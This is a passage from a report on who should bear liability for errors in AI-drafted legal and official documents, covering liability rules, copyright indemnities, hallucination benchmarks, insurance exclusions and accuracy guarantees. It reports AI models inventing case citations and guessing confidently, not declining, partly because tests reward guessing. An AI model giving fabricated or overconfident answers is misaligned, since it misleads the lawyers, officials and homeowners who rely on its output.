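Both parties can reduce errors, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a rule leaving either with nothing at stake gives that party too little reason to prevent them. It notes that the person who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while whoever designed the faulty part of the system is not. This is true of most cases in which courts have punished lawyers for fabricated citations.

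Developers also affect how well people check. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, people rely too much on AI partly because of a system's design and the setting in which they use it. A drafting tool could show the flood map beside the sentence that names the zone, so that checking it takes a few seconds. If only signers are liable, a developer earns nothing from building this unless buyers notice the difference.

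The argument for signer liability also assumes that signers judge the tool correctly. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) compares users who judge a tool's accuracy correctly with users who overestimate it. When users judge it correctly and can pay for the harm, making them fully liable works best, because the developer can charge more for a better tool. Users who overestimate the tool check too little, and they may also pay for the wrong level of accuracy. For example, a lawyer might believe that a tool gets 99 percent of citations right when the true figure is 90 percent. If the developer raised the true figure to 95 percent, the lawyer would hardly notice and would not pay more.

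In that situation, giving the developer part of the liability can help but isn't certain to. A developer that pays for errors wants to prevent them, but it also knows that users check a more accurate tool less, which raises the amount it pays, so accuracy may rise or fall. In this model, too, the user's share of the loss is part of the user's reason to check, so shifting some of it to the developer can reduce checking.

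The case for developer liability gets stronger as the tools improve. De Chiara and colleagues found that user liability can be the better rule only while it leads users to check and the checks are worth their cost. Once a tool is reliable enough, even a user who bears the whole loss has good reason to stop checking, and only developer liability still pushes accuracy up. In the county's case, if a check costs $2 and always works, and an error costs $20,000, checking every letter is no longer worthwhile once fewer than one in 10,000 is wrong. Some drafting tasks may reach that point well before others, so a single rule for all official documents could suit some of them badly.

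Researchers disagree about who can prevent errors in professional work at the lowest cost. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes a compensation scheme for some physical injuries but treats legal and financial AI separately, and thinks that there it may well be the developer or the adviser. An article in Lawfare favours product liability because it looks for defects in the product rather than examining the developer's practices, which are often opaque, and so encourages safer design from the start. That would help with a tool that never uses a map, but less with an occasional wrong sentence from a carefully built tool.

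*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) studies products whose users harm strangers and can't afford to pay for the damage. If the users are much alike, the most efficient rule is shared liability, in which users pay what they can and the manufacturer pays the rest. An immune county has the money, but its incentives are like those of a user who can't pay, so the same rule might work.

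In the example, suppose the county paid $2,000 of each $20,000 loss and the developer paid $18,000. The improvement would save the developer $90,000 a year and cost it $50,000, so the developer would make it. The county's checks would then still catch 15 errors, saving it $30,000 for $20,000 of work, so it would keep checking. This holds as long as the county's share is above about $1,330 per error. A fairly small payment by the public body might therefore protect most of the benefit, although the real figure would depend on how long checks take and how well they work, which few offices measure.

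De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the user liable unless they checked the output, in which case the developer pays. This gives users a strong reason to check, sometimes too strong, because they may check only to escape liability. A county might then have employees click a box marked "reviewed" on every letter. Once a tool is so reliable that users stop checking, the developer owes nothing and loses its reason to improve the tool.

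A rule that makes the developer pay only if it was careless would avoid some of these problems. Obidzinski and Oytana's 2022 paper found that a negligence rule generally produces the best result where courts can apply it. But a court then has to know how much care was enough, and the radio host's claim against OpenAI in Georgia failed on that point. Shavell's 2008 article notes that negligence rules work badly for things courts find hard to judge, such as research and development, and much of what anyone would want from a model developer is reliability research.

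Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* suggests borrowing a product liability doctrine that lets a court treat certain malfunctions as evidence of fault. It also proposes letting people recover purely financial losses when a model does something closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. A wrong flood zone probably would not qualify, but an invented court ruling might, since a person who made one up would be committing fraud.

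Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between developers and the organisations that use their systems according to how much each was to blame, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) explains. The law covers only discrimination claims about certain important decisions, so the buyer of the flooded house could not use it.

Any of these rules would apply only to the errors that somebody traces. Shavell's 2008 article gives the standard answer, which is to raise damages to make up for the errors that go untraced. If victims trace one error in five, the developer should pay $100,000 for each $20,000 loss, so that on average it pays the full cost. Courts would be reluctant to award five times the harm for an honest mistake, and a developer could fairly complain if victims turned out to be tracing most errors.

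The developer can also influence what anyone can prove. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) warns that developers of medical systems can design both the advice and the record on which their liability later depends. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) found that a provider that shares losses with a human reviewer will shape its advice around the point at which the reviewer decides to look more closely, and may group very different cases together. A drafting tool might put the same warning on every letter, which would help its maker in court without helping the employee decide which letters to check.

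## What developers have done where errors cost them money

If financial costs influence developers, they should work harder to prevent errors they pay for than errors they don't. Copyright allows a rough comparison because, since 2023, the large developers have covered business customers against copyright claims but still don't promise that what their models write is true.

### The copyright promises of 2023

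In November 2022 programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code. One of their lawyers, Matthew Butterick, claimed that the tool's training had violated open-source licences. Companies that used such tools began to ask whether they might face lawsuits too. In June 2023 Adobe promised to cover users of its image generator, Firefly, against intellectual property claims, according to *Microsoft commits to cover copyright violation costs for GenAI services*.

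Microsoft followed on September 7. Smith and Nowbar (2023), in *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, wrote that the company would defend paying users of its Copilot products and pay any judgment or settlement. They cited customers' worries as a reason and said that if a paid product creates legal trouble, "we should make this our problem rather than our customers' problem." The promise took effect on October 1 (Microsoft, 2023), and in November the company extended it to its Azure OpenAI service. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar promises by January 2024, so a once unusual term became standard in about seven months.

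Microsoft's promise carries conditions like those in other developers' contracts. One is that customers use the product's content filters. Smith and Nowbar presented this condition as an incentive for everyone to respect copyright. An analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), which advises Microsoft's customers, warned that the conditions might work as a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft.

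In mid-2022, some months before the lawsuit, GitHub already offered a filter for code that matched public code, so the threat of paying may not have produced the filters. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether infringing output fell after the promises, or on how much developers have paid under them.

The promise was also easier to make for copyright than it would be for accuracy. Copyright owners can sue the developer directly, so covering the customer adds less to what the developer might have to pay anyway. The buyer of the flooded house has a much weaker claim against the developer, so a promise to cover false statements would be mostly new cost. A copyright filter can also compare the output with existing works, while a drafting tool can't check a flood zone unless someone connects it to the map. Fabricated citations are the accuracy errors most like copyright in this respect,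 because a program can look up each case.

The comparison shows that developers will accept a large, uncapped risk when customers would otherwise hesitate to buy. Public buyers have complained about false statements, but there is little sign that they have refused to buy.

### How often the tools are wrong

The 17 to 33 percent error rate for legal research tools comes from tests run in 2024 and is now dated. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. The rate includes false statements and real sources that do not support the answer, though people often quote it as a rate of invented cases. Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42 percent.

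These companies had advertised much better results. According to *Hallucination-Free?*, Casetext wrote in 2023 of "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. An advertising slogan gives a law firm much weaker grounds for a claim than a warranty in its contract.

By October 2025, AI tools had outscored lawyers on one test. Vals AI's *VLAIR* put 200 US legal research questions to three specialist legal AI products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. The AI tools' answers were 79 to 81 percent accurate and the lawyers' 71 percent, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). ChatGPT did as well as the specialist products.

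Invented case citations have not fallen as steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model and looked up more than 8,000 resulting citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. The rate fell from around 25 percent for GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that last rate, a brief that cites 20 cases would contain one or two false citations on average. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

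GPT-5.1 is a year old, and newer results are better. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives AI agents 120 legal tasks, such as reviewing a set of contracts, and checks the finished work against the documents supplied. It counts an error as material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Several of OpenAI's models average 0.03 material errors per task, or about one error every 33 tasks, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averages 1.68. Three AI models do the grading, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, but a 56-fold gap is too large to be explained by grading errors.

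A buyer could easily miss that gap. Muse Spark met 96.0 percent of the graders' other criteria, the highest figure among the top 15 entries, and OpenAI's specialist legal model met 94.4 percent. A law firm that compared them only on those criteria would have preferred Muse Spark, which made far more false statements.

Factual recall has improved quickly too. Artificial Analysis runs a second test, of difficult factual questions, that adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, with a maximum score of 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it that November, the best models scored only slightly above zero. The top score reached 33 in an early 2026 ranking and 44 after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 now ranks first with 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped the questions that had become too easy.

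Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 percent of the questions right, so its score of 67 implies that it gets about 12 percent wrong and leaves about 9 percent unanswered or partly answered. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. For two versions of Gemini 4, that share is 4 percent. The model with the most right answers is therefore not the best at declining to answer when it would be wrong, and an office that writes flood letters may care more about the second ability. Claude Fable 5.2 also averages 0.75 material errors per task on the legal test at its highest setting, so a good score in one kind of work is a poor guide to another.

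An answer's wording is of little help to a reviewer looking for errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), the models' answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the rest. But 75.3 percent of the wrong answers expressed no doubt, so an employee who checked only answers that expressed doubt would miss most of the errors.

Software can do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI models look for them. The best, GPT-5 with access to a case database, found 84.4 percent of the errors, but judging by its overall score, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. The researchers blamed some of the failures on the difficulty of getting case law and page numbers without a commercial subscription.

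### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues traced part of the problem to tests that give wrong answers and "I don't know" the same score of zero. In the 2025 version of the argument, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading guide could still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained invented facts. They also argued that search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves the score on average whenever the search finds nothing.

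Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models decline to choose when every answer offered is wrong. Judges often cite a case and summarise its holding in brackets. Demir removed these summaries and asked models to choose the right holding from a list that included "none of these." In 1,670 of 5,314 passages, the right holding was missing from the list. Six text-generating models chose a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of those passages. These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest systems may do better.

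Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them still chose a wrong holding in 30 percent of the passages with no right answer. It also declined to choose in 26 percent of the passages that did have one, while none of the text-generating models did so in more than 8 percent. But accepting the best text-generating model's answer only when a decision model agreed with it halved the number of wrong citations. The decision models cost about six cents or less per thousand questions, so the main expense is paying someone to review the answers when the two models disagree.

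Whether that expense is worth paying depends on who bears the loss. The OpenAI paper proposes a penalty for wrong test answers. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm that wrong answers cause in real use, but the researchers thought this impractical because the harm varies with the task and the user.

Liability would set the penalty for an error case by case. Suppose a correct AI-drafted letter saves a county $40 of staff time and a wrong one costs someone $20,000. If both sums count in full, the tool should answer only when it is at least 99.8 percent likely to be right. For a party that got the full $40 saving but bore only 1 percent of the loss, the threshold would be about 83 percent.

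Some test designers have changed their scoring without a law requiring it. Artificial Analysis subtracts points for wrong facts, and in the latest version of its legal test, a single material error reduces a task's score to zero. Harvey, a legal AI company, worked on the change after its own studies found that false statements strongly affected which drafts lawyers preferred.

### What the improvement does and doesn't prove

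The top factual score rose from about zero to 67 in roughly a year. During that time, developers' contracts still disclaimed accuracy, and no court was known to have made a developer pay for a false statement in an official document. Developers therefore make large gains on these scores without being liable to people harmed by errors. Competition is the obvious explanation, since companies publicise the scores and customers read them.

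Liability may still affect developers indirectly. A lawyer who faces a $500 fine for each fabricated citation has good reason to prefer a tool that rarely invents cases, and Harvey's findings on what lawyers prefer may partly reflect fear of such fines. If so, penalties on signers give developers a market incentive to reduce errors. That incentive is missing where the signer pays nothing, as with an employee of an immune county.

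Reputational pressure leads companies to correct some errors but not others. In June 2023 Westlaw and Lexis both copied an invented case into their databases because the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* had attached it to the ruling. A librarian at the UNC Law Library emailed contacts at both companies the next morning, and within days they had removed the text and added a warning. They did this without a court order, but the error was public, embarrassing and cheap to fix.

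Companies can also keep unfavorable results private. At least one major vendor took part in the Vals test of legal research and then did not want its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Other well-known companies did not take part. Published scores may therefore overstate how well the products lawyers use perform.

The data cannot separate these causes. Models became more capable in general over the same period, which would have raised factual scores even if developers had not tried to reduce errors. The large developers all work under similar contracts, so there is no comparison group that doesn't pay for errors. Developers were also already facing defamation lawsuits, which may have prompted some of the improvement. A fair test would need two similar products whose makers differed only in what they owed for errors.

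### Insurers are writing AI out of ordinary policies

An insurer that pays for errors has a reason to want fewer of them. It could indirectly reward developers of reliable tools by charging less to cover those tools. So far, many insurers have chosen to avoid the risk instead.

Most American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 the office released three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover claims by outsiders. The widest, described in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, when the harm arises from generative AI. The second, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025),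 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and finished work.

Saka, Reidy and Fasulo (2026), who represent policyholders, write in *When AI gets it wrong* that the broadest exclusion could end cover for any claim with an alleged causal link to generative AI. A police department with this exclusion in its policy might have no cover if an AI-drafted report defamed someone. In California, the department must keep the first AI draft, which would help the insurer show where the false sentence came from.

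For the flood letter, the county would claim under its errors and omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes, because general liability policies rarely cover purely financial loss. Saka and colleagues report that one insurer, Berkley, appears to be adding absolute AI exclusions to that kind of policy too. Others, including AXA, Coalition and Munich Re, are selling policies that expressly cover AI, possibly at a higher price. The law firm Fenwick describes both moves as the end of a period in which insurers covered AI by default because their policies did not mention it.

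Public bodies have had trouble finding out whether their insurance covers AI. In *AI, Risk, and the Public Sector*, Hiett describes directing a council of 46 local governments in North Carolina that was preparing a chatbot for people who care for elderly relatives. Hiett asked whether the council needed more insurance and learned that none of the insurers' policies covered AI operations. The existing insurer then cancelled the council's policy, which Hiett attributes to the question. The council had 30 days' notice and found a broker who arranged separate AI cover, so it was never uninsured.

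That council's experience may not be typical. Many American local governments insure through pools, in which members cover one another's claims. Each pool writes its own terms, so neighbouring counties using the same drafting tool could have different coverage.

There is little sign yet that premiums are lower for reliable tools. An exclusion applies equally to a model that makes 0.03 material errors per task and one that makes 1.68. Hiett found that many brokers could not assess the risk. However, a lawyer at Clyde & Co said in Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* that the new forms help insurers define and price AI risk. Prices may start to reflect error rates in separate AI policies.

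An insurer might cover the full $200,000 that the county's ten errors a year cost other people. If the developer then halved the errors, the insurer would save $100,000 and could offer a discount larger than the $50,000 the improvement costs. But an immune county has few claims to insure, so its premium would hardly change.

### Guarantees that sellers have tried

The oldest familiar guarantee comes from tax software. If a calculation error in TurboTax makes a customer owe a penalty or interest, its maker, Intuit, pays it. Intuit doesn't pay the tax, which the customer owed anyway, and it doesn't cover wrong figures that the customer typed in. If an error leaves someone $3,000 short, with a $600 penalty and $200 of interest, Intuit pays $800 and the customer pays the $3,000. The guarantee has lasted for many years, partly because the program applies fixed rules that Intuit can test once for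 all customers.

Most guarantees for AI cover average performance. Munich Re has insured AI sellers' performance guarantees since 2018. Under this kind of guarantee, the seller promises a measured level of performance, and the customer receives money if the tool falls short. Saka and colleagues mention Armilla, a start-up backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market that offers warranties on AI products. When Armilla launched its liability policy in 2025, its chief executive gave the example of a tool whose accuracy dropped from 95 to 85 percent. Such cover protects a customer if the tool gets worse, but one false letter from a tool that still performs at 95 percent is within the error rate the seller predicted, so the buyer of the house would probably receive nothing.

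Paying by result can reward false answers. Intercom, a customer service company, introduced a chatbot in 2023 at 99 cents for each conversation it resolved. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, so Intercom also earns 99 cents when a customer believes a false answer and leaves.

The main change in government contracts is the GSA clause that requires reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy. It has been in force for less than two months, and no dispute under it has become public.

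A much older rule covers flood zone findings like the one in the flood letter. Since 1994, US law has allowed mortgage lenders to use an outside company's finding on a property's flood zone only if the company guarantees its accuracy. Companies still sell these findings to lenders for a small fee, so an accuracy guarantee is evidently affordable when an official map settles the answer. If a seller of drafting tools capped its guarantee at $20,000 a letter and got one zone in 10,000 wrong, the guarantee would cost it about $2 a letter.

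However, the guarantee protects the lender. A homeowner harmed by a wrong finding may recover nothing from the company that made it, as *Audler v. CBC Innovis* showed.
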